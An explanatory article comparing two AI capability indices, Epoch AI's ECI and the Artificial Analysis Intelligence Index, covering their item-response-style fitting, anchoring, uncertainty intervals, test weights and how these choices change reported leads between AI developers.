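# Composite capability indices and item response models for comparing AI developers

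## What is a composite capability index, and why compare AI developers with one?

A composite capability index is a single number that sums up how well an AI model does across many kinds of task. Its publisher calculates it by combining the model's results on a set of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because an index puts all models on the same scale, people use these indices to estimate how far one developer is ahead of another, or how far American developers are ahead of Chinese ones. Two often-quoted examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA Index), from the company Artificial Analysis.

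### The trouble with single benchmarks

The simplest way to compare two developers is to compare their scores on one good benchmark. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence did this on 5 October 2026, when he put the best Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The 3% is the gap on a benchmark called LiveBench, where, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, in which a version of V4.1 Flash scored 32 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Both results are correct, but they come from different tests, and a reader's impression of the gap would depend heavily on which one they had seen.

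Part of the problem is that each benchmark covers a narrow skill. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the nine in the AA Index, gives a model 70 scientific research tasks to carry out at a computer's command line. HLE-Diamond, another, consists of 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In late October 2026, Anthropic had the top model on four of the nine benchmarks, OpenAI on two, and Google, Meta and China's Moonshot AI on one each. Anyone who wanted to show that any one of these five developers was ahead could therefore find a benchmark to support the claim.

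Benchmarks also reach *saturation*, the state in which the best models score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. For example, in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Two models from the second half of 2024, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, scored 91%. The three models' GSM8K scores are nearly the same, but the ECI puts the Qwen model about six points below the other two.

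A benchmark that is too hard can't rank models either, because they all score close to zero. The same GPT-4 got 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. A benchmark is useful only while it is neither too easy nor too hard, and that period can be short. When Artificial Analysis adopted the second version of CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics questions, it dropped 30 of them because seven leading models had already solved those 30 in all five attempts.

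The remaining difficulty is missing results. The *score matrix* is a table with a row for every model and a column for every benchmark, and in public data most of its cells are empty. One edition of the ECI, with models up to September 2025, drew on 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks. A full table would have 5,733 cells, so at most about a fifth were filled. The gaps aren't random, because developers choose which results to announce and evaluators rarely run new models on tests that are no longer difficult. As a result, two models a researcher wants to compare may have few or no benchmarks in common.

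### From models to developers

An index scores models, so comparing developers requires a rule for which model represents each company. The usual rule is to take the best one. But many current models have an *effort setting*, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and the score can depend heavily on it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the AA Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, where each task costs about ten times as much. That 23-point range is nearly three times the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's best model. In its chart of progress over time, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model's highest-scoring setting, which is a sensible way to show what a developer can do at its best but a poor guide to what most customers get for their money. More effort doesn't always raise the score. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, GPT-5 has 150.0 points at medium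 effort and 149.6 at high.

People also compare groups of developers, especially those that release their models' weights with those that don't. Weights are the learned numbers inside a model. An *open-weight model*, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is one whose creator has published its weights, so others can run it on their own machines. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* prefers this term to "open source" because many of these models' licences don't meet the full definition of open-source software.

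The *frontier* is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. A *lead* is the difference in index points between the best model of one developer or group and the best of another. In late October 2026, when OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra, had 57 points on the AA Index, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was one point. A *lag* is the time between the leader reaching some level of capability and the follower reaching it. GPT-4 illustrates both measures. It has 125.7 points in Epoch AI's 2025 data, and Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, has 119.9, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic that summer was almost six points. Anthropic passed GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, a lag of eleven and a half months. A given lead corresponds to a shorter lag when the follower improves faster, so it matters which of the two a commentator quotes.

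### Two ways to build an index

The AA Index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis picks a set of tests, runs the models on all of them itself, and averages the results using weights it has fixed in advance. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and the company runs every model under identical conditions. A school works out a final grade from several exams in the same way, and in both cases anyone can see how the number was calculated. When the tests change, the average measures something different, so scores from different versions can't be compared. No model had got worse when the company released version 4.0 in January 2026, but the top score fell from 73 to 50.

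The ECI is a *latent scale*, which means that it measures a quantity nobody can observe directly. The quantity has to be inferred from test results, much as psychologists infer general ability from the separate parts of an IQ test (a comparison that Epoch AI itself makes). Epoch AI gathers available results from its own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, then jointly estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks from a pool that Epoch AI now puts at 41. Old and new models can therefore be placed on one scale even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks, which is the main reason for building an index this way. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, so 150 tells us only that a model ranks above one at 140.

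The two designs serve somewhat different purposes, and Artificial Analysis has published both since October 2026. Its new Progress Index puts models released years apart on a continuous scale. Like the ECI, it uses item response theory to estimate that scale.

### The examination analogy

School exams can illustrate item response theory. Suppose Anna got 80% on Paper A and Ben got 60% on Paper B. We can't compare their marks directly, because Paper B may have been harder. But suppose a few dozen pupils sat both papers, and those who got about 80% on Paper A mostly got about 45% on Paper B. Anna would then probably have got about 45% on Paper B, where Ben got 60%, so Ben looks like the stronger pupil despite his lower mark.

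Nobody knows in advance how hard the papers are or how able the pupils are. The statistician starts with all the marks and looks for the abilities and difficulties that together come closest to producing them. If some pupils sat Papers A and B, and others sat B and C, then A and C end up on the same scale even if no pupil sat both. Epoch AI's published data on three mathematics benchmarks is linked in this way. No model has a result on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, a far harder set of problems. But five models have results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and dozens have results on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, so OTIS Mock AIME links the easy test to the hard one.

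Psychometricians, who specialize in mental and educational measurement, developed item response theory in the 1950s and 1960s. Frederic Lord worked on it at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, and the mathematician Georg Rasch did parallel work in Denmark. The theory deals with single questions, or "items", whereas the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item. This may be why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, describes its method only as similar in spirit to item response theory.

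The blogger datamager, who built an AI index on the same principle, offers the SAT as a model because the American university entrance test changes its questions every year and its scores stay comparable. This is a little too optimistic, since scores stay comparable only as long as somebody maintains the links between one set of questions and the next. When the SAT's owner redesigned the test in 2016, it had to publish tables for converting old scores into new ones.

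The analogy also depends on the two papers testing similar abilities. If Paper A is in French and Paper B is in physics, the calculation still ranks the pupils, but it's no longer clear what the ranking measures. One has to check against the data whether AI benchmarks are alike enough for the method to make sense.

### Who publishes the two indices, and who uses them

Epoch AI is a nonprofit whose *Our funding* page lists donations of $70,000 or more. One grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, accounts for over 90% of the listed money, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, which all have models in the index, and some of that work bears directly on the ECI. Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper, and members of its safety and alignment team helped write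 it, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product. FrontierMath, which counts towards the ECI, came out of a project with OpenAI.

Artificial Analysis is a business with outside investors, including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Andrew Ng. It sells data subscriptions, market reports, advice and custom benchmarking. It also invites AI developers to contact it about private benchmarking and launch support, so its customers can include the companies it ranks. Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* states a policy that providers can't pay for results, changes of method or a listing.

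Outsiders can check the two organizations' indices to different degrees. Epoch AI has made the ECI's code public. Artificial Analysis describes its method in great detail, but 60% of its index now rests on tests with private questions or withheld answers. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models on the tests, but it also stops anyone else from repeating the measurement in full.

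Journalists use both indices to report how close the competition between AI developers is. In January 2026, The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* relied on the AA Index to conclude that the three companies were level. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* used the ECI to argue that competition had become much fiercer. GPT-4 held first place for about a year. After it lost the lead in February 2024, first place changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. It is less clear how much official bodies rely on either index. Artificial Analysis lists the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the OECD among those that have publicly referred to its index, but the list doesn't show what they cited or why.

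### Three choices

Anyone who builds an index has to decide which tests go in, how much each one counts, and what to do about missing results.

The choice of tests alone can greatly change the size of a lead. When Artificial Analysis replaced much of its set in October 2026, the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points to 12 (counting Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were still to be released). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), remarked that the index had begun to measure something else and that open models had not become worse overnight. Practical limits also affect which tests an index includes. Epoch AI needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks that rate models by head-to-head contests, the way chess players are rated. Artificial Analysis includes such benchmarks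 by converting their ratings to a fixed range.

Artificial Analysis openly sets its benchmark weights by hand, so the percentages reflect a judgement about which kinds of work matter. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to set the weights, giving more weight to benchmarks whose results better distinguish between AI models. Epoch AI therefore doesn't have to choose percentages, but its results still depend on which benchmarks it happens to have collected.

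Artificial Analysis mostly avoids missing results by running every test itself, which is expensive. Its pages can still show an estimate for a new model while the evaluation is pending (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). Epoch AI accepts the gaps and uses a statistical model to score a newly released system with four results on the same scale as one with twenty.

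## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index place models and benchmarks on one scale?

Every ECI value comes out of one equation. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers, one belonging to the model and two to the benchmark:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The graph of expected score against capability is an S-shaped curve. It is almost flat for very weak models, climbs through the middle and flattens again near 100%.

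### Capability, difficulty and slope

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, C − D is zero and σ(0) is one half, so difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the expected score rises around that point. A few extra points of capability take a model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding on a steep benchmark, while the same change takes many more points on a shallow one because its tasks differ more widely in difficulty.

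Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual datasets, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two follow from the equation.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
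|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 158 | 73% | 93% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

To get from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The rows for 150 and 158 are 8 points apart, which is roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and its GPT-5.5, from April 2026, which has about 158 points in Epoch AI's data. Moving from 150 to 158 should raise a model's score by about 14 percentage points on WeirdML, from 59% to 73%, and by about 21 on ARC-AGI, from 72% to 93%. The next 8 points, from 158 to 166, add about twice as much on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI, where a model at 158 has little left to gain.

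On a given benchmark, each ECI point multiplies the odds of success (the expected share of success divided by the expected share of failure) by the same factor, e^α, anywhere on the scale. This factor is 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI, so an 8-point lead multiplies the odds by about 1.9 on WeirdML and 5.4 on ARC-AGI.

### From scores back to capability

In practice Epoch AI has the scores and wants the capabilities, so it needs the equation in reverse. If we already knew a benchmark's difficulty and slope, a score s would imply a capability of

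C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Suppose a new model scores 73% on WeirdML and 85% on ARC-AGI. The first score implies a capability of about 158 and the second about 154. The single value that minimizes the sum of the squared errors in the two predicted scores is about 155.

The steeper benchmark counts for more because its scores measure a model's capability more precisely. Suppose results on both benchmarks typically differ from their expected values by 10 percentage points. Near the middle of the curve, a difference of that size changes the implied capability by about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 2 on ARC-AGI. A result's statistical weight in the index is proportional to the square of the curve's slope, so a mid-range ARC-AGI result would count for almost seven times as much as a mid-range WeirdML result. Results count for less as scores approach 0% or 100%, where a wide range of capabilities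 lead to nearly the same score.

In reality the difficulties and slopes are also unknown, so the computer has to estimate them along with the capabilities, as in the examination example.

Anyone can convert an ECI value into expected scores on particular benchmarks, but an expected score is only an average over models with that value. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had an ECI of 138.1, and an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had 138.6. On OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, the Claude model scored 36% and the Gemini model 73%. Such large departures from expected scores are due partly to noise and partly to the fact that one number can't describe a model completely.

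### Where the zero and the unit come from

The predicted score depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. It stays the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. It also stays the same if you reverse the sign of all three values, which puts the worst model at the top. Benchmark data therefore can't determine where zero lies or how big a point is. Someone has to choose both, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water.

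*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fixes its scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning about short sentences, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. The researchers also tried other benchmarks as the reference point, and the estimates changed very little.

The public index uses the same kind of scale as the paper but sets its zero point and unit with two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 apart in the paper, so stretching that gap to 20 points makes one of the paper's units worth about 24 ECI points and puts WinoGrande's difficulty near 87. GPT-4's score of 1.60 in the paper becomes 125, close to the 125.7 it had in an early public edition.

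The Claude anchor is the version released in June 2024, not the October 2024 update of the same name, which scores about four points higher. For GPT-5, Epoch AI originally used the medium effort setting, but its newer tables give all of a model's settings the same value. Epoch AI chose 130 and 150 only because they put scores in a convenient range, and says it may revisit them. The scale has no maximum.

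### The 2025 fit

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath, under consistent conditions. The other scores came from outside sources, which didn't always run different models with the same supporting software. When a model had results from several test settings, the researchers kept the highest. They avoided systems tuned specifically for one benchmark and dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The main analysis covers data from 2023 onwards because earlier results are sparse.

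The index has 179 model capabilities, 38 benchmark difficulties and 38 benchmark slopes. The WinoGrande convention fixes two of these values, which leaves 253 unknowns to estimate, with about five scores per unknown.

The index estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes by regularised least squares. Capabilities and difficulties start at 0 and slopes at 1. The computer predicts every score from these values and adds up the squared errors, plus a small penalty for large parameter values (the "regularised" part). It then adjusts the values repeatedly until it can't reduce the total any further, which usually takes a few seconds. Without the penalty, some estimates could grow without limit. For instance, if every model scored zero on a benchmark, the fit could always improve slightly by raising that benchmark's estimated difficulty.

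The fitted equation had a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical prediction misses by about 10 percentage points. The researchers also tried replacing the S-curve with a simpler shape, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which had an error of 0.0095. The two shapes did about equally well on scores held back from the fit. The S-curve is therefore a reasonable choice, but these results don't show that it is better than the simpler line.

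The difficulty of a very new benchmark is hard to estimate when even the best models get very few tasks right, because all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve and give little information about where it starts to climb. If the best model scores 2%, for example, the benchmark's difficulty would be about 19 ECI points above that model's capability with a slope of 0.21, but about 49 points above it with a slope of 0.08. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason.

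Another weakness is that the index treats a whole benchmark as a single item. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would roughly double the weight of its questions in the fit, although no model had answered anything new. Working with individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmark publishers don't release results at that level, and the researchers preferred to cover more benchmarks.

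### The current Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares, which produces one best value for each unknown, with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values. The Bayesian fit combines the scores with a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone looks at the data.

Epoch AI seems to have switched to Bayesian modelling in the summer of 2026. Its comparison of open and closed models, which used data up to 28 May 2026, still measured uncertainty with an older technique, the bootstrap. A table from about 1 September shows the two anchor models without any uncertainty, as the new method would. Epoch AI's only stated reason for using Bayesian modelling is that it naturally builds uncertainty into its results. The pool of benchmarks has hardly grown since the paper, with 41 in the June 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Overview*.

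The central equation is the same as before. What is new is an explicit account of how far actual scores tend to stray from expected ones. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a *beta distribution*, a family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Its mean is the expected score from the equation, which we can call μ (mu). Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

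2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is a noise level that the fit estimates separately for each benchmark (it is unrelated to the logistic σ). The standard deviation of actual scores is σ_b when the expected score is 50%, and it shrinks towards zero at both ends of the curve. For example, if a benchmark's noise level is 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's prior for the typical benchmark, actual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. A benchmark with erratic results gets a higher noise level, so the fit gives it less weight. Least squares gave a 10-point miss the same weight on every benchmark and at every expected score.

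A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first clips every score to the range 0.001 to 0.999.

The priors for capability and difficulty are flat and very wide, so every value from −50 to 50 on the internal scale starts out equally plausible. Epoch AI does not assume that newer or larger models are better, or that particular companies build better ones, so any rise in the index over time comes from the benchmark scores.

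The priors on slope are *hierarchical*, which means that the benchmarks partly share information. The fit uses all of them together to estimate how much slopes vary. The fewer informative results a benchmark has, the more its estimated slope is pulled toward the typical value. This should help with the newest and hardest benchmarks, whose scores alone give little information about the slope. The noise levels have the same kind of prior, with an upper limit of 0.5, the largest possible standard deviation for a quantity between 0 and 1.

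To fit the model, Epoch AI needs a temporary zero and unit for the scale, so it sets the average benchmark difficulty to 0 and the geometric mean of the slopes to 1. Adding one very hard benchmark would shift this zero, but the shift doesn't affect the published values because Epoch AI uses the anchor models to reset the zero and unit at the end.

No formula gives the answer directly, so Epoch AI uses a program that estimates it by *sampling*. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, and combinations that fit the scores and the priors better appear more often. Capability, difficulty and slope are hard to separate (a benchmark can look harder if the models that took it look stronger), which slows the sampling. Epoch AI therefore does a short trial run to estimate how the unknowns vary together, then uses the result in a main run of four independent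 chains of 1,000 draws each. It checks that the chains agree and reruns the program with more draws if they don't.

Finally, Epoch AI converts every draw to the public scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

A model's published ECI is the average over the draws. Its 90% *credible interval* runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the draws, so with 4,000 draws, about 200 lie below the interval and 200 above. If the statistical model and its priors are right, the AI model's capability has a 90% probability of lying inside the interval.

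### Which models get in

The Bayesian version also has a stricter rule for including models than the 2025 fit. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 "after normalization" (an adjustment of the raw scores). Once a model qualifies, the Bayesian version uses all its scores, including those near 0 or 1.

GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, cited in the previous section, both fall outside the range, so neither would help it qualify. Under the old rule, both would have counted towards the minimum. The stricter rule means that a developer's newest model qualifies only if someone has tested it on enough benchmarks that it still partly fails, however many near-perfect results it has.

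### Guessing floors and flawed questions

The equation assumes that a model with no ability scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%, but on many benchmarks neither assumption holds. If each question has four answer options, a model that knows nothing should still score about 25% by guessing. Epoch AI acknowledges in its plain-language account of the method that very weak models score at a random baseline, which is often but not always 0%.

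If scores are not corrected for guessing, weak models look stronger than they are. In the equation, a score of 25% corresponds to a capability about 5 ECI points below the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 0.21, and about 14 points below if it is 0.08. A model that was guessing blindly could be far weaker than that.

Psychometricians often deal with guessing by adding the floor to the equation as a further parameter. Epoch AI's equation has no such parameter, so any correction has to happen in the scores before the fit, and this is probably part of what its normalisation does, though Epoch AI doesn't define the term in its *Methodology*. The standard correction is

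(score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

On a four-option test, this formula turns a raw score of 25% into 0% and one of 62.5% into 50%. If Epoch AI uses it, the entry rule's range of 0.1 to 0.9 corresponds to raw scores between 32.5% and 92.5%. A raw score of 30% would then be too close to guessing to count.

Flawed questions cause the opposite problem by lowering the highest score a model can reach. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions, a perfect model will score about 90%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that high error rates limit the best achievable score on some benchmarks, but neither its equation nor the current one includes such a limit. Correcting for it would be harder than correcting for guessing, because the chance score can be calculated from the number of answer options, while finding the true maximum means checking the questions one by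 one.

The Bayesian version may be more sensitive to this problem than the old one because it assumes very little noise near the top of the curve. With a noise level of 0.1, a model with an expected score of 99% has a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. If the flawed answer key limits that model to 90%, the shortfall is more than four standard deviations. To account for it, the fit has to lower its estimate of the model's capability, make the benchmark's curve shallower, or raise its estimate of the benchmark's noise. If it lowers capability, the estimates for the best models fall the most, since those models reach the limit. Results on other benchmarks reduce this error but may not remove it.

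### How to read the intervals

Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in every draw, so neither model has an interval any more. In the table that Epoch AI published with its data to late May 2026, GPT-5 also had 150 points, but with an interval from 146.4 to 157.6. Epoch AI calculated that interval with the bootstrap. It repeatedly drew a random sample from its collection of scores, with some scores appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitted the statistical model each time to see how much the results moved.

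Every other model's interval now includes the uncertainty about GPT-5, because each interval describes a position relative to the two anchors. GPT-5's benchmark results are no more certain than before. The table below compares the intervals from May with those Epoch AI published around the start of September.

| Model | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 (155.8 to 167.5) | 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) |
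| GPT-5 | 150 (146.4 to 157.6) | 150 (no interval) |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.7 (147.0 to 156.5) | 149.6 (148.6 to 150.8) |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.0 (121.5 to 134.0) | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) |
| Llama 2-70B | 113.1 (109.1 to 116.8) | 113.6 (106.0 to 117.5) |
| MPT-30B | 99.9 (96.9 to 103.1) | 100.0 (90.3 to 106.2) |

The intervals of recent models have become much narrower, while those of the two models at the bottom of the scale have become wider. GPT-5.1's interval shrank from almost 10 points to just over 2, and MPT-30B's grew from about 6 to 16. New data and the new method both contributed, but the pattern is what one would expect from a change of reference point. In May, the intervals of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro all extended about 7 or 8 points above their published values. This suggests that much of the uncertainty was about the position of the upper part of the scale as a whole, and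 that these models would have moved up or down together. Fixing GPT-5 at 150 removes that shared uncertainty from the intervals of nearby models and adds it to those at the other end of the scale.

GPT-5.5 Pro's narrower interval now reflects only the uncertainty in how far the model is from GPT-5, measured in units of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It therefore does not mean that Epoch AI has become twice as sure how capable the model is.

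That unit is uncertain, and the uncertainty affects scores more the further they are from the anchors. A model at 160 is above GPT-5 by half the gap between the anchors. If the true gap is 10% larger than the estimate, that model belongs at about 159, and a model at 170 belongs at about 168. Today's leading models are all above 150, so their scores depend on extending the scale beyond its upper anchor.

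Comparing a model with an anchor is easy because the anchor's score is fixed. GPT-5.1's interval in September includes GPT-5's fixed score of 150, so the data don't clearly separate the two models. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval lies entirely above 150, so it is clearly ahead of GPT-5. Comparing two models that aren't anchors takes more care. Their estimates can move together from draw to draw, so their intervals may overlap even when one model is ahead in nearly every draw.

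A comparison of two models should use their scores from the same draw. Epoch AI did the equivalent with its bootstrap samples when it measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones. It counted an open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher than that leader in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's published ECI to be higher than the earlier leader's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

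## How does the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combine its tests, and what do its weights do?

The AA Index is much simpler to calculate than the ECI. Artificial Analysis turns each of a model's test results into a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a fixed percentage, and adds up the products:

AA Index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … )

Here s is the model's result on a test and w is the test's *nominal weight*, the percentage Artificial Analysis assigns to it. The weights add up to 100%, so a model with a perfect result on every test would score 100.

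### The nine tests

Version 5.0.1 of the index has been current since November 2026. It has the same tests and weights as October's version 5.0, but Artificial Analysis regraded one test, CritPt, after its creators made the grading more robust. Each of the four categories counts for 25% of the index. In the table, "private" means that the questions or the answers are secret.

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Private |
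|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce files such as spreadsheets and memos for 91 tasks in simulated business projects | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out 657 office workflows across simulated business apps | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer 100 professional questions about long documents | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make 132 changes to real open-source projects, good enough for a maintainer to accept | Yes |
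| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete 66 technical tasks at a computer's command line | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Complete 70 scientific research tasks at the command line | No |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer 3,000 factual questions, or admit to not knowing | Yes |
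| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer 1,000 very difficult academic questions | No |

The tests vary so much in length that individual questions have very different weights. One CritPt physics problem is worth a quarter of an index point, as much as 25 questions on HLE-Diamond. A model that reliably solved four more CritPt problems would gain a full point, which was the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in late October.

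Anything outside the nine tests has a weight of zero. The index mainly covers English text, and Artificial Analysis measures speech and multilingual ability separately. A Chinese developer therefore gets no credit in the index if its models work better in Chinese than American models do.

### Putting unlike results on one scale

Most of the nine tests already produce a percentage, but their grading rules differ in strictness. On GDP.pdf, an answer earns nothing unless it meets every criterion on the grader's list. AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but a task scores zero if the model breaks a "guardrail" (a rule about what it must not do).

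A test's grading rule can matter as much as its weight. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA with partial credit, but the model had fully completed only 41.6% of the workflows. Counting only complete workflows would have lowered its index score by 1.3 points, even though the test has a weight of only 5%.

AA-Briefcase needs a conversion because it rates models by head-to-head contests. Each model gets an *Elo rating*, as in chess, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Under the standard formula, a model 200 points ahead should win about 76% of the time.

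In AA-Briefcase, each contest compares two models' submissions for the same task. An AI judge decides which has the better analysis and, in separate contests, which is presented more professionally. AI judges also check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail requirements, and Artificial Analysis turns those results into simulated contests. It then combines all three kinds of contest into one rating per model, on a scale where GPT-5.5 at medium effort has 1000 points.

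The judges in the head-to-head contests are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all made by developers that the index ranks. Artificial Analysis uses three judges to reduce the risk that one favours work from its own model family. Any remaining favouritism would hurt developers with no judge on the panel, such as Meta and Moonshot AI.

To bring the rating into the index, Artificial Analysis uses this formula:

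s = (Elo − 500) / 2000

A rating of 500 or less becomes 0, and one of 2500 or more becomes 1. A lead of 200 Elo points is 10% of the range, so at a weight of 15% it adds 1.5 index points. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was about 85 Elo points ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the current formula, that lead adds about 0.6 index points.

The 2000 in the formula affects leads in the same way as a weight. If Artificial Analysis had chosen a range of 1000 points instead, every Elo difference within the range would add twice as much to the index, as if the test's weight had gone from 15% to 30%. Changing the 500 would raise or lower all models inside the range by the same amount, without changing the leads between them. Artificial Analysis says it may update these reference values as models improve.

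A model's Elo rating can also change when new opponents are added, even if the model itself stays the same. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model. This keeps old index scores stable, but two models added months apart may have ratings based on different sets of opponents. It also makes the index harder to reproduce because, as Raschka points out, the published Elo can keep changing after the index rating is frozen.

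The difference between the official score and a simple average of the category scores is often negligible. Using published results from early November, Raschka calculated category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. Their average is 26.05, and the model's official score was 26.0.

### Knowing things and admitting ignorance

AA-Omniscience enters the index as two results. Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, has a weight of 10%. The non-hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. It equals one minus the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. A model can improve its non-hallucination rate by saying that it doesn't know.

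Suppose two models each answer 1,500 of the 3,000 questions correctly. Of the other 1,500, the first model gets 1,200 wrong and declines to answer 300, while the second gets 300 wrong and declines 1,200. Both earn 5 index points for accuracy. For avoiding hallucinations, the first earns 1 point and the second earns 4, so the second finishes three index points ahead despite equal accuracy.

A program that replied "I don't know" to all 3,000 questions would therefore earn 5 index points. Developers are unlikely to exploit this, since they would give up the larger number of points for accuracy. But it shows that a score of zero on the AA Index doesn't correspond to zero ability, and that a score of 50 doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 25.

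### Nominal weight and effective weight

It's tempting to read a 15% weight as meaning that a test determines 15% of the result. In fact, a nominal weight only sets a rate of exchange. One percentage point on FrontierCode, at 15%, buys as much as three on GDP.pdf, at 5%. How much each test contributes to a lead also depends on how far apart the models are on that test:

contribution to the lead = nominal weight × gap on the test

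Suppose two tests each have a nominal weight of 10%, and the leading model beats its rival by 3 percentage points on the first and 30 on the second. The first test adds 0.3 points to the model's overall lead and the second adds 3, so the second produces about 91% of their combined contribution. This share is the test's *effective weight*, and it is ten times that of the first test even though their nominal weights are equal. Statisticians who study university rankings and other composite indicators have long warned against confusing nominal and effective weights.

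When version 5 came out, IT之家 reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 points on the index.

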